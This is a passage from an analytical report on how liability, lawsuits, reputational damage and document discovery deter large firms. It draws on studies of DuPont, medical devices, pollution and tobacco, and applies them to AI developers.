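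The company could change the bonus, but it has few ways to make employees bear the cost of an accident. Shavell (1997) points out in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* that dismissal is usually the worst penalty an employer can impose on a careless employee. For example, the operator of a nuclear power plant could cause hundreds of millions of dollars in injuries by mistake but risks losing only a $50,000 job. The plant's owner could raise the salary to $70,000 to make the job more worth keeping, which would be profitable if the operator's extra care reduced expected damages by more than $20,000.

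Even so, the owner will probably stop raising the wage too early. A higher wage is an expense for the owner, but for society it only transfers money to the operator. The best wage for society might be $120,000. But high wages also raise the price of electricity above its true cost, so people buy too little of it. Shavell therefore finds that the best level of damages could be higher or lower than the harm.

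In his model, higher damages also do not always make employees more careful. If the damages are small, the company can dock an employee's pay by the full amount after an accident, and the employee takes as much care as the company wants. Once an accident costs the employee all their pay, the company can increase the penalty only by raising the wage that a careful employee earns. At first the raise costs more than it saves, so over some range higher damages do not change the employee's care. Above that range the company pays the higher wage and care improves again, but never to the level the company would choose if it could pass on the whole loss.

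Shavell still thinks courts should ordinarily set damages equal to the harm. They rarely know enough to calculate a better amount, and higher damages could lead the company to overspend on safety equipment and make other employees too cautious. He notes that criminal penalties could also give employees a stronger reason to be careful.

In the model, the company cannot see how careful its employees are. A developer can easily check whether its engineers ran a required test, so the problem should be smaller for such tests. It will have more trouble telling whether they looked hard for a danger that would have delayed the launch. An engineer who would lose valuable shares if dismissed also has much more at stake than Shavell's plant operator.

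### Suits against directors

Shareholders can sue directors personally for ignoring a danger, but they sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it injured. The legal basis is the 1996 Caremark ruling from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. It requires directors to set up a system for monitoring whether the company complies with the law, and to respond to the warnings it produces. For more than 20 years, courts dismissed almost every such suit at an early stage.

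That changed in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. The court allowed shareholders to sue directors who had no system for overseeing food safety, on which a company that sells only ice cream depends entirely. Courts then applied this duty of oversight to much larger companies. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max aircraft, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents about the company's handling of safety, and a judge let their suit against the directors go ahead in 2021. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

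Boeing's directors therefore lost little money, but the rulings have probably affected what boards discuss. If a danger is central to the business, directors can no longer defend themselves by saying that no document shows they knew about it, because courts may treat the lack of documents as evidence that they failed to ask. Shapira and Zingales report that law firms responded by advising clients to put safety risks on the board's agenda and to keep careful records. Such advice might have helped at DuPont. After questioning its chief executive, even Bilott had the impression that the executive had not known the worst about PFOA.

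A developer's directors would find it hard to argue that the safety of its models was a side issue, so the Caremark duty to monitor could help with risks that never reach senior managers. It would do less about dangers that the board knows about and accepts. Directors who discuss a lawful but risky launch and approve it because it is profitable have done the monitoring that the duty requires. Shareholders may also not want to sue if most of the harm falls on strangers.

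These suits have also become harder to bring. In 2025 Delaware's legislature restricted shareholders' right to inspect company documents, which they often need to show that directors ignored a warning. Shapira and Zingales are unsure whether courts will continue to scrutinise directors as closely as they did after *Marchand*.

### Which of these problems AI developers face

Delay is probably less of a problem for AI than it was for PFOA. A worm that escapes from a developer's test environment could disrupt computers within hours, and investigators might trace it within days. The lawsuits would still take years, but a delay of a few years would not change the decision in the testing example. At a discount rate of 8%, the tests save $60 million if the firm pays after three years and $51 million if it pays after five. Harms that build up slowly would be closer to the DuPont case. If heavy use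 of chatbots damaged children's development, for instance, researchers might need a decade to establish it.

A developer in a hurry may care more about delay than these figures suggest. If it believes it can earn 20% a year by building data centres, and has no cheaper way to raise money, a delay of three and a half years in paying damages is enough to make the tests unprofitable. A rich developer has less reason to discount future damages so heavily, because it can borrow at a much lower rate, keep building and pay the damages later.

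When harm happens quickly, the people who approved a launch are also more likely to still be in charge when the company has to answer for it. They cannot count on retiring first, as DuPont's directors could. Growth bonuses are still a problem because a manager can collect one for a launch this quarter even if the accident happens next quarter. A developer could reduce this problem by withholding part of the bonus for a few years, while DuPont would have had to withhold it for decades.

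Low odds of being held liable are the most serious of these weaknesses for AI, though the odds vary greatly with the kind of harm. If a chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide, the family may find the whole conversation on the person's phone. They then know whom to sue, though they still have to prove that the conversation contributed to the death. Victims of AI-assisted theft may not know whom to sue, and even if they do, they may be unable to prove that the thief would have failed without the model.

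One DuPont plant contaminated the water of 70,000 people, so researchers could compare their health with that of people elsewhere. The victims of AI-assisted fraud, however, are scattered, and several developers' models could have helped the same criminal. If a developer expects to pay for only one theft in a hundred, a safeguard that prevents $75 million of theft saves it $750,000 in damages.

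## What studies of liability and safety have found

If the threat of damages makes people careful, injuries should increase when a law weakens the threat. Most research on tort law and safety tests this prediction. For example, when a state limits the sums that injured patients can win, researchers compare its injury rate with the rate in states that kept their old rules.

The results conflict. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, a chapter of the Cambridge Handbook of Compliance, summarized reviews of research on medical malpractice, car accidents, defective products, pollution, workplace injuries and company directors. They found conclusive evidence only for directors. In the other fields, they write, the research proves neither that tort law deters nor that it fails to deter.

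Under no-fault insurance, people injured in a car crash claim compensation from an insurer and largely lose the right to sue the careless driver. Six studies found that fatal accidents rose by 2% to 15% in places that adopted this system, and five found no effect.

The evidence on directors may be weaker than it looks. Seven studies found that companies took more risks with shareholders' money when their directors had insurance against shareholder suits. For example, they were more likely to overpay for other companies and to have to correct their published accounts. But the insurance may not have caused the risks, because directors who plan to take risks have a good reason to buy more insurance. The losses also fell on the companies' own investors, not strangers.

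Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, found more support for deterrence in older evidence, partly because he also counted interviews and surveys. He rejected the strong claim that people take exactly the care economic models predict, because negligence is still common, but accepted the moderate claim that tort law prevents some carelessness, though less than the models predict.

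A Harvard team examined the records of 31,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and found that negligence had injured about one in 100. Members of the team later estimated that malpractice liability had reduced the rate of such injuries by about 30%.

If Schwartz is right, the formula for expected damages can predict whether a firm will take more care, but not how much more. He thought fine-tuning liability rules to produce an exact level of care was probably a waste of effort.

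### Patients' injuries after caps on damages

The best recent evidence for deterrence comes from hospitals. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages patients could win for pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared hospitals in those states with hospitals elsewhere and found that preventable injuries became more common after the caps.

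In a 2015 review for Jotwell, law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom described an early version of the study, in which a broad range of avoidable injuries rose by 10% to 15% compared with 26 other states. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not visibly rise.

Engstrom found the result surprising, because malpractice suits should be a weak threat. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue. Insurers pay most of the damages, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on the doctor's own record. In a laboratory game that van Rooij and Brownlee describe, students cooperated less and less over time even when they faced damages equal to the harm. Damages prevented this decline only if a claim was likely enough to succeed or the damages were tripled. Doctors may overestimate their chance of being sued, which would help explain why a weak threat affected them.

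Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and estimated that liability plays at most a modest role in improving care. Van Rooij and Brownlee discuss eight studies of caps on pain-and-suffering damages, six of which found no link between caps and the quality of care. Another found fewer deaths among heart patients aged 45 to 65 in states with caps, although caps should lead to more deaths if the threat of damages makes care safer.

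Zabinski and Black point out that earlier studies tended to count deaths and to look only at the first years after a cap. That could explain why those studies missed a gradual increase in less serious injuries. But their own billing records do not include every injury, and Zabinski and Black concede that something other than the caps may have changed in the five states.

### Why the largest firms are hard to study

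Researchers can compare thousands of doctors, hospitals and drivers, but they have much less data on very large firms, which are few and rarely have serious accidents.

Comparing states is also a poor way to test how damages affect a firm that sells in all of them. If Texas caps damages, a hospital in Houston faces a weaker threat than one in a state without a cap. But a carmaker sells the same car in both states and will probably not design a less safe one for Texas. If the cap did affect the design, the change would reach every state, and a comparison between states would miss it. Viscusi's comparison of states with and without punitive damages has the same problem.

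Insurance makes it even harder to apply findings about doctors to large firms. Schwartz notes that many large manufacturers, including Ford, pay claims themselves instead of buying liability insurance. These manufacturers save money whenever they prevent an injury that would have led to a claim, while most doctors save nothing. Studies of doctors may therefore understate how strongly damages affect a large company.

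### What manufacturers told researchers

Several researchers in the 1980s asked large companies what they did. RAND interviewed nine large manufacturers and concluded in 1983 that product liability strongly influenced design. Schwartz noticed that the report's account of the interviews supported this conclusion for only one of the nine.

In 1987 the consulting firm Egon Zehnder telephoned 101 senior executives at the largest public companies in the United States. More than half said the threat of liability had led their company to add safety features, and a fifth said their company had decided not to introduce a product. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed risk managers at 232 major corporations. About 32% said product liability had led their company to make a product's design safer, and 37% said it had led their company to improve its labels.

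The Conference Board then wrote to 2,000 chief executives, and about 270 replied. It asked separately about claims their companies had faced and claims they expected.

| What the company did | Because of actual claims | Because of expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Improved product safety | 35% | 19% |
| Redesigned products | 33% | 13% |
| Improved warnings | 47% | 21% |
| Discontinued product lines | 36% | 11% |
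| Decided against new products | 30% | 9% |

In the economic model, a firm takes care because it foresees the damages. These companies acted roughly two to three times as often on claims they had already faced as on claims they only foresaw. Some of the difference may arise because companies with dangerous products face more claims. But if firms mostly learn from being sued, liability will do least to prevent new kinds of accidents, and firms will have no time to learn if the first such accident is catastrophic.

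The surveys have weaknesses. Only one chief executive in seven replied, and those with strong feelings about lawsuits were probably the most likely to reply. Executives also like to take credit for safety. Schwartz saw little reason to doubt their answers, but the percentages do not show how large a claim had to be before a company took notice.

His own interviews are more informative about small claims. The risk manager of a large supermarket chain told him that the chain charged the cost of each accident to the store where it happened. The store's profit determined its manager's bonus, so a customer's fall cost the manager money. When the risk manager asked senior executives to pay for an expensive safety measure, they often doubted that pleasing customers was worth the cost. They usually agreed if the measure would have prevented a recent successful claim. Sums far too small to affect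 the chain's accounts could therefore change what it did, though usually only after someone had been hurt.

Even a government can respond to an award it could easily pay. For years, the city of Santa Monica and local property owners had urged California to put a median barrier on a dangerous stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway. In 1983 a jury awarded $2.1 million to the widow of a driver who had died there in a head-on crash, and days later the state announced that it would build the barrier. The timing suggests that the verdict influenced the decision, though perhaps more through embarrassment than through the money.

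Evidence on carmakers, which were among the largest companies in the country, is mixed. Schwartz cites a study by Graham, who found that verdicts had led manufacturers to make some safety changes sooner than they otherwise would have. But when he analysed 38 years of road deaths, Graham did not find that product liability had been a major cause of safer driving.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

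Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied firms that operate in many states by comparing plants owned by the same company in regions with different rules.

A parent company normally risks only what it has invested in a subsidiary. Some federal courts had relaxed this limit under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land. These courts made a parent pay when its subsidiary could not, if the parent controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, merely could have controlled it. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected both tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent was liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The ruling changed little in regions where courts had already protected parents.

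Akey and Appel's data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% compared with the others. Their output did not rise, but they made at least 15% fewer waste-reducing changes to their production processes. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not protect, did not pollute more.

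This liability came from a statute, not tort law, and the average clean-up cost $43 million, several times the $10 million award in the earlier example. But these companies faced a choice similar to DuPont's 1984 decision about the incinerator.

Pollution increased by about 17% where the parent was publicly traded. Public companies tend to be larger, so this is evidence against the idea that big firms ignore liability. Akey and Appel suggest that how public companies pay their executives may explain the stronger response. The increase came mainly from companies whose executives gained most from swings in the share price, as holders of share options do.

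Akey and Appel also divided the public parent companies by how close they were to financial distress. Pollution increased about three times as much among the weaker half as among the stronger half. They attribute this to struggling companies cutting spending on pollution control to pay more urgent bills. If so, wealth removes one reason for carelessness. The difference could also mean that financially secure companies give less thought to liability. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the protected and unprotected plants differed in other ways. A company can also be safe from bankruptcy and still be far less rich than Alphabet.

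The pollution increased mostly at subsidiaries with poor credit scores, which were the least likely to be able to pay for a clean-up. A rich company can therefore escape some liability by placing a dangerous activity in a poor subsidiary. Large chemical companies may do this deliberately. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies may have moved their dirtiest plants into lower layers without making them any dirtier.

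### Device makers under mass litigation

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) is the study that comes closest to isolating very large defendants. It followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. Patients filed more than 215,000 cases against 16 of them, over products such as artificial hips.

Galasso and Luo measured how often each firm asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new device. For the kinds of device that led to lawsuits at some point, a firm had a 37% chance of applying in any year without active litigation. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the chance fell by around 40%, to about 22%. It recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended. Applications from other firms that made the same kind of device also fell, by about half as much. The defendants introduced as many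 products as before in other areas.

The drop was not significantly different when the defendant won, so the firms were probably reacting to the litigation itself and not only to the damages. One likely reason is that lawyers could use a safer design as evidence that the old one was defective, so firms delayed the improvements that lawsuits are supposed to encourage. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that this use of new designs was a real concern.

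The devices that did appear during and after litigation seem to have been safer. Fewer injuries and deaths were reported with them, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the risk to a patient. Doctors might also have stopped using these devices on their sickest patients. During litigation the firms filed more patents that mentioned safety, but this increase ended with the lawsuits.

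These results show that rich firms respond to very large-scale litigation, but they do not show how such firms respond to one family's claim. A firm with active litigation over a kind of device faced an average of 913 new cases a year, while Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI.

The study also found direct evidence that a firm's chance of being held liable depends on what victims' lawyers can find out. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of some medical devices report problems to a database hidden from the public, which received 5.8 million reports. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as hidden reports did.

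### Useful products withdrawn

A firm can also avoid liability by abandoning a product, and the public loses if the product was worth having. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, won almost every lawsuit that blamed the drug for birth defects, but withdrew it because of the cost of defending the suits. Schwartz thought the withdrawal probably harmed the public, since no other drug seemed to work. He was less sure that the public lost when Monsanto decided not to sell an asbestos substitute for fear of lawsuits. Monsanto considered it a very good product, but the Environmental Protection Agency had identified it as a possible cause of cancer.

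The clearest example involves DuPont, which supplied a polymer to Vitek, a maker of artificial jaw joints. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the material, and DuPont earned a few thousand dollars from it in total. When the implants began to break up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont because it could pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

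DuPont stopped selling materials to the makers of any permanent implant. Other suppliers did the same, and about 60% of suppliers in one survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022) found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* that this greatly reduced innovation in implants such as heart valves and artificial hips, which had nothing to do with the lawsuits.

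In an earlier draft of the study, Galasso and Luo estimated that new implant patents fell 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. The drop affected both small and large implant makers, but the suppliers' own research on polymers continued as before. The draft also included an estimate that the lost devices cost the public at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failed implants. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents recovered four to five years later.

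Liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore's finding that large US firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research in the 1980s. In their own earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that device makers patented less after states reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment. Suppliers of implant materials were unusual in that they earned almost nothing from a market that exposed them to enormous claims.

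DuPont left the implant market even though it could easily afford the legal costs, but it kept using PFOA, which was far more profitable and eventually cost it much more. The profit from each activity seems to have mattered more than the company's total wealth, as the formula for expected damages predicts. A frontier developer might withdraw a little-used feature after a few lawsuits but keep selling its main model after hundreds.

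## How lawsuits damage a firm's reputation, and with whom

A firm that is sued can lose customers as well as money in damages. This could matter a great deal for a rich defendant, because a large company owes no more than a small one for the same injury but has far more business to lose.

Economists usually measure lost reputation with an event study, which looks at what happens to a firm's share price when bad news breaks. They first subtract the part of the change that the wider market explains:

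abnormal return = R − (α + β · M)

R is the return on the firm's shares over the day, and M is the return on the whole market. The numbers α and β come from the months before the news and describe how the shares normally move when the market does.

Suppose a £10 billion company's shares normally rise and fall in step with the market. On the day a regulator fines the company £20 million, its shares fall by 3% and the market falls by 1%. The abnormal fall is 2%, or £200 million. Subtracting the fine leaves £180 million, which economists attribute to reputation. Investors apparently expect customers to buy less from the company, or lenders and suppliers to demand better terms.

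Researchers can estimate reputational damage from a fall in share price only if they know when investors heard the news and how much investors then expected the company to pay. In the United States, the investigation, the ruling, the penalty and the private lawsuits often become public at different times over several years. By the day of the verdict, the share price may already reflect most of the damage.

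### Forty British announcements

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided most of this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and January 2011. The Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks, insurers and markets, and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Investors hardly ever sued afterwards, because English law made such suits difficult.

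Of 341 announcements, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else might have moved the share price, leaving 40. The table shows the average result over three days, as a percentage of each company's market value.

| | All 40 cases | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
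|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.12% | 0.18% | none |
| Change attributed to reputation | −1.41% | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Across all the cases, the loss of reputation was about nine times the fine, or five times the fine and compensation together. When the misconduct harmed customers or investors, the loss was about 18 times the fine. When the misconduct harmed third parties, there was no loss, and the small gain was not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues suggest investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found something worse.

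The unexplained loss in value did not differ significantly between misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertising, and misconduct that did not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information. This is some evidence against the possibility that the loss was only profit firms gave up by ending the misconduct. A bank that has to stop selling a misleading product loses the profit from it even if every customer stays.

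The size of the payment did not predict the loss of reputation either, so even a modest penalty could come with a large loss of reputation. This could change the decision in the testing example, where a developer that pays for only one accident in three skips the $40 million tests because they save it just $25 million. Suppose the accident would injure the developer's own users, always become public and cost the developer 2.31% of its value through lost reputation. Since the tests cut the chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, they would save a company worth $1 trillion about $350 million more, which would make them worth running. They would save a company worth $10 billion only about $3.5 million more, which would not. The threat to reputation can therefore deter a rich firm more than a poor one.

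The 2.31% is probably too high for a trillion-dollar company facing a lawsuit. The companies in the study were worth £23 billion on average, and the larger ones tended to lose a smaller share of their value, though this pattern disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The announcements also reported a regulator's findings, whereas a lawsuit starts as an accusation. Armour and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that looked at a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller losses of reputation than earlier research had. But the trillion-dollar developer would run the tests even if an accident cost it only 0.1% of its value in lost business.

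### Why harm to strangers costs so little business

Customers who learn that a bank has misled other customers have reason to fear that it will mislead them too. But a bank that lets criminals launder money does not make its customers' accounts less safe. Even customers who disapprove get the same service at the same price, so most stay. Armour and colleagues note that most earlier research, which the economist Jonathan Karpoff surveyed in 2012, found the same contrast between wrongs against a firm's customers and wrongs against others.

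The 14 third-party cases are a weak test of how people react to serious injuries. They involved failures to guard against money laundering, attempts to move share prices and failures to report trades, none of which causes visible injuries that newspapers could show. With so few cases, the study could also have missed a small loss.

Pollution is a better test, because it can make people ill. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, and that companies with larger penalties lost more. Investors seem to have estimated the legal bill and expected little loss of business beyond it. DuPont's pollution fits this explanation, since people who bought non-stick pans had no reason to fear the drinking water near the factory in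 West Virginia.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with both the original data and more recent cases, and got the same result. For polluters, then, the legal penalty was nearly the whole deterrent. The average legal penalty had risen over time, but companies' market values had risen faster, so penalties had become smaller relative to the firms that paid them.

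Some newer evidence suggests that harm to strangers may cost firms more than this. *Hacking corporate reputations* covers data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events from RepRisk, a database of corporate controversies. Share prices fell 1% to 1.5% around both kinds of event. That fall could partly reflect the fines and damages investors expected, but more customers also left after the RepRisk events. The controversies in such a database range from pollution to mistreatment of customers, so the average does not show how customers respond to harm that affects only strangers.

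In *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a VoxEU summary of the British study, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties. Customers already punish a company that mistreats them, but a company that harms strangers may lose only what the law makes it pay.

### Which AI harms would drive customers away

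By the same reasoning, an AI developer would lose business over an accident only if customers could protect themselves by switching to a competitor.

| Harm | Victims | Would switching protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical or legal advice | Users | Yes, if the competitor's model is more accurate |
| Leaked conversations or company files | Users and business customers | Yes, if the competitor's security is better |
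| A chatbot that encourages suicide | Users and their families | Yes, if the competitor's safeguards are better |
| A cyberattack that a criminal carries out with the model | Mostly strangers | No |
| A biological weapon that someone builds with the model's help | Potentially anyone | No |

ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users, so if a criminal used OpenAI's model for a large cyberattack, it would hit many of the company's own customers. Cancelling their subscriptions would not protect them, because the criminal could keep using the model. But if a worm escaped from a developer's test environment, a business customer such as a bank might leave, because it could reasonably wonder whether the developer was also careless with the bank's files.

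Research on data breaches at other companies suggests how much a leak might cost. After a breach of customers' personal data, the average firm lost 1.1% of its market value and its yearly sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points, according to NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018). For a company worth $2 trillion, 1.1% is $22 billion. But customers may soon forget. After a breach in the hotel industry exposed more than 380 million customer records, the company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered, according to Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*.

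Reputation should therefore give developers a reason to prevent bad advice, leaks and harm to vulnerable users, even when the likely damages are small. It should do much less to prevent cyberattacks and biological misuse, and developers are also less likely to be held liable for those.

### The ChatGPT boycott

There is little evidence so far on whether users, business customers, investors or staff leave an AI developer after an injury or a lawsuit. The clearest case of users leaving came after OpenAI announced a contract with the US Department of War on 28 February 2026. Anthropic had just turned down a contract with the department in a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

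*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a single day, according to estimates by the app-data company Sensor Tower. One-star reviews rose by 775%. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), using the same company's data, reports that people downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT uninstalls later peaked at about 200% above their average.

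The effect on ChatGPT use was much smaller. In the first days, its daily US users were down only 2% on the previous week. Visits to its US website fell by 17%, but Lee seems to have compared a Sunday with a Monday, so some of that may be the usual weekend dip. ChatGPT led Claude in downloads every day from 6 March until at least June. That month, TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) reported that uninstalls had fallen back towards their average.

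OpenAI lost ground to competitors. ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell below half in March and stood at 46.4% in May, while Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% over a year. The boycott may have contributed, but Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, describes other troubles, including new advertisements in ChatGPT and a sudden change of strategy. Google was also building its Gemini assistant into Android phones and its other products. Still, the number of monthly ChatGPT users grew by 62% in a year. The boycott's organisers said 4 million people had joined, which would be less than 0.4% of those users.

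The boycott partly contradicts the theory that customers leave only when they fear for themselves. Some users may have worried about being surveilled, but few are likely to have expected an autonomous weapon to target them. People will sometimes leave a company over what it might do to others, especially if a competitor has just refused to do the same and the competitor's app is free to try. Customers rarely have such a clear alternative when a company is sued.

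### Whether users can leave

The risk of reputational damage deters a firm only if its customers have an alternative and are willing to switch. Many ChatGPT users seemed unwilling to switch in 2025. For most of that year, fewer than 10% of them visited a competitor, according to *Dream machine* (2026), and only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of four leading AI products.

A survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) suggests the opposite. Only 17.6% of respondents used a single chatbot, and most used two or three. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT. The survey was small, with only 45 Claude users, and people who agree to a survey about chatbots have probably tried more of them than most. But TechRadar also describes users in 2026 as having little loyalty and being ready to switch for a better model, a lower price or even a company's politics.

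Users can therefore leave more easily than the 2025 figures suggest, though this could change. Someone can replace a stand-alone chatbot in minutes, but Gemini is built into phone, email and office software that many people already use. A business that has built products on one developer's model may need months to replace it. And users who think every chatbot gives equally bad advice have no reason to switch.

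### Developers without a share price

Until 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private, so they had no daily share price from which to measure what a scandal had cost them. A private developer still loses revenue if customers leave, and investors may pay less for its shares when it next raises money. But its managers get no immediate signal of the damage, and researchers cannot do an event study.

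This objection now applies mainly to OpenAI. xAI's owner, SpaceX, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI filed for a listing in June but warned that it "may be a while" (DW, 2026). Until then, investors can react to news about OpenAI by trading shares in SoftBank, the Japanese company that offers the most direct stock-market investment in it. Those shares fell by as much as 13% on reports that OpenAI would delay its listing, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI Waiting for $1 Trillion* (2026).

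The new share prices will not be much use for measuring reputation for some time. CBS News reported that Anthropic's stock reached $114.99 on its first day of trading and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon. Nobody could detect a 2% loss amid swings of 17% in a few hours. Armour and colleagues used 260 trading days of earlier prices to establish how each share normally moved, and Anthropic will not have that many until about the end of 2027. Until then, researchers could simply compare its shares with the market, but the result would be less precise.

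The older listed companies pose the opposite problem, because AI models are only part of their business. If Gemini gave dangerous advice and lost a tenth of its users, Alphabet would still have its income from search advertising, so its share price might barely move, though the managers responsible for Gemini would notice the loss.

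## What the exposure of internal documents does

Customers can avoid a careless developer only if they know it was careless. Much of the evidence is in the developer's own test results and messages, which a lawsuit can force it to hand over. A family claiming $10 million can often obtain the same safety files as a state claiming $1 billion, although a judge may refuse requests that cost too much for the size of the claim. Even a small suit could influence managers who fear what those files would reveal.

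### How documents get out

Discovery begins only if the judge denies the defendant's request to dismiss the claim. The judge can then punish a company that refuses to hand over documents. Usually only the two sides see the documents at first. They become public if a lawyer attaches them to a court filing or shows them to a jury, and the judge does not seal them. Journalists can then report on them, regulators can investigate, and other victims can use them in their own suits.

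In one suit against General Motors, an engineering expert discovered that someone had secretly changed the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch to make the car less likely to stall. The discovery led GM to recall 2.6 million cars (Joanna Schwartz, *Introspection Through Litigation*, 2015). The recall cost GM far more than any one plaintiff could have won.

A company can try to keep its documents out of public view by asking the judge for a protective order, which bars the plaintiff's lawyers from sharing them outside the case. It can also claim attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the company cannot hide a test result by emailing it to a lawyer, but it can make the plaintiff contest the privilege claim on each document.

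The company can also settle, which is easier for a rich one. Suppose documents revealed at trial would cost a $1 trillion developer 0.1% of its value, or $1 billion. The developer would gain by paying a family $100 million to drop a $10 million claim. Damaging documents therefore make carelessness more expensive even if they stay secret, because they raise the price of a settlement. But if they stay secret, regulators and other victims don't learn about the danger.

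Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, only days into a trial. In the podcast transcript *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), guest Meetali Jain described the settlement as a way to spare Mark Zuckerberg from testifying and regretted that the audits it requires will not be public.

### What documents add to bad news

Lawsuits seldom reveal corporate wrongdoing for the first time. In a study of 1,099 cases of financial misconduct, cited in *Reputation Through Litigation* (Shapira, 2016), a class action helped break the news in only 73. Investors usually first learned of the misconduct from whistleblowers, reporters or the company's own accounts.

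Shapira, who later co-wrote the DuPont study, argues that litigation gives the public a second opinion. People may already know that a product injured someone, but not whether senior managers knew about the defect. Internal emails can show whether they did, which helps customers judge whether the company is likely to cause similar harm again.

The public's first reaction to reports of harm can be too harsh or too lenient. In 1986 Audi lost customers over reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, but the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Ten years later Odwalla sold contaminated juice that harmed several small children. Shapira thinks the public forgave the company too easily because it had a reputation for being responsible. A developer known for its caution might get the same benefit of the doubt until a suit exposed its test records.

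Polinsky and Shavell had cited both cases to argue that publicity already punishes the makers of dangerous products, so product liability may be unnecessary for widely sold products. Shapira replies that publicity works as well as it does partly because lawsuits supply reliable facts. His evidence, mainly case studies and interviews with litigators, journalists and crisis consultants, makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how much a damaging document hurts a firm. *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law*, which examines press coverage of famous cases, concludes that a judge's harsh words do not necessarily hurt a company's reputation.

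When the victims are strangers, customers may stay even after they read the documents. Exposure can still make the company more likely to be held liable in later suits. In the testing example, a developer that expects to pay for only one accident in three skips the tests. If it expected documents from an early suit to help later victims win, it might expect to pay for two in three. The tests, which cost $40 million, would then save it $50 million, so it would run them.

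### Cigarette makers and Meta

The cigarette industry is the best-known example of documents helping later plaintiffs. For decades the companies defeated almost every smoker who sued. In 1994 someone leaked thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 memo in which its top lawyer called nicotine addictive. Minnesota then sued the industry and obtained millions of pages through discovery. The judge ordered the companies to hand over some 39,000 documents they had claimed were privileged, because privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud.

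Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in 1998 before the jury reached a verdict, but it insisted on public access to the documents. A settlement can therefore make documents public if the plaintiff insists, and a state has more reason to insist than a bereaved family does. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on the documents when she ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking.

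The leak came 31 years after the lawyer wrote his memo, so the executives of the time had little to fear for their own careers. The prospect of discovery did affect behaviour, though not always for the better. In 1985 another Brown & Williamson lawyer suggested treating some of the company's research files as "deadwood" and shipping them abroad.

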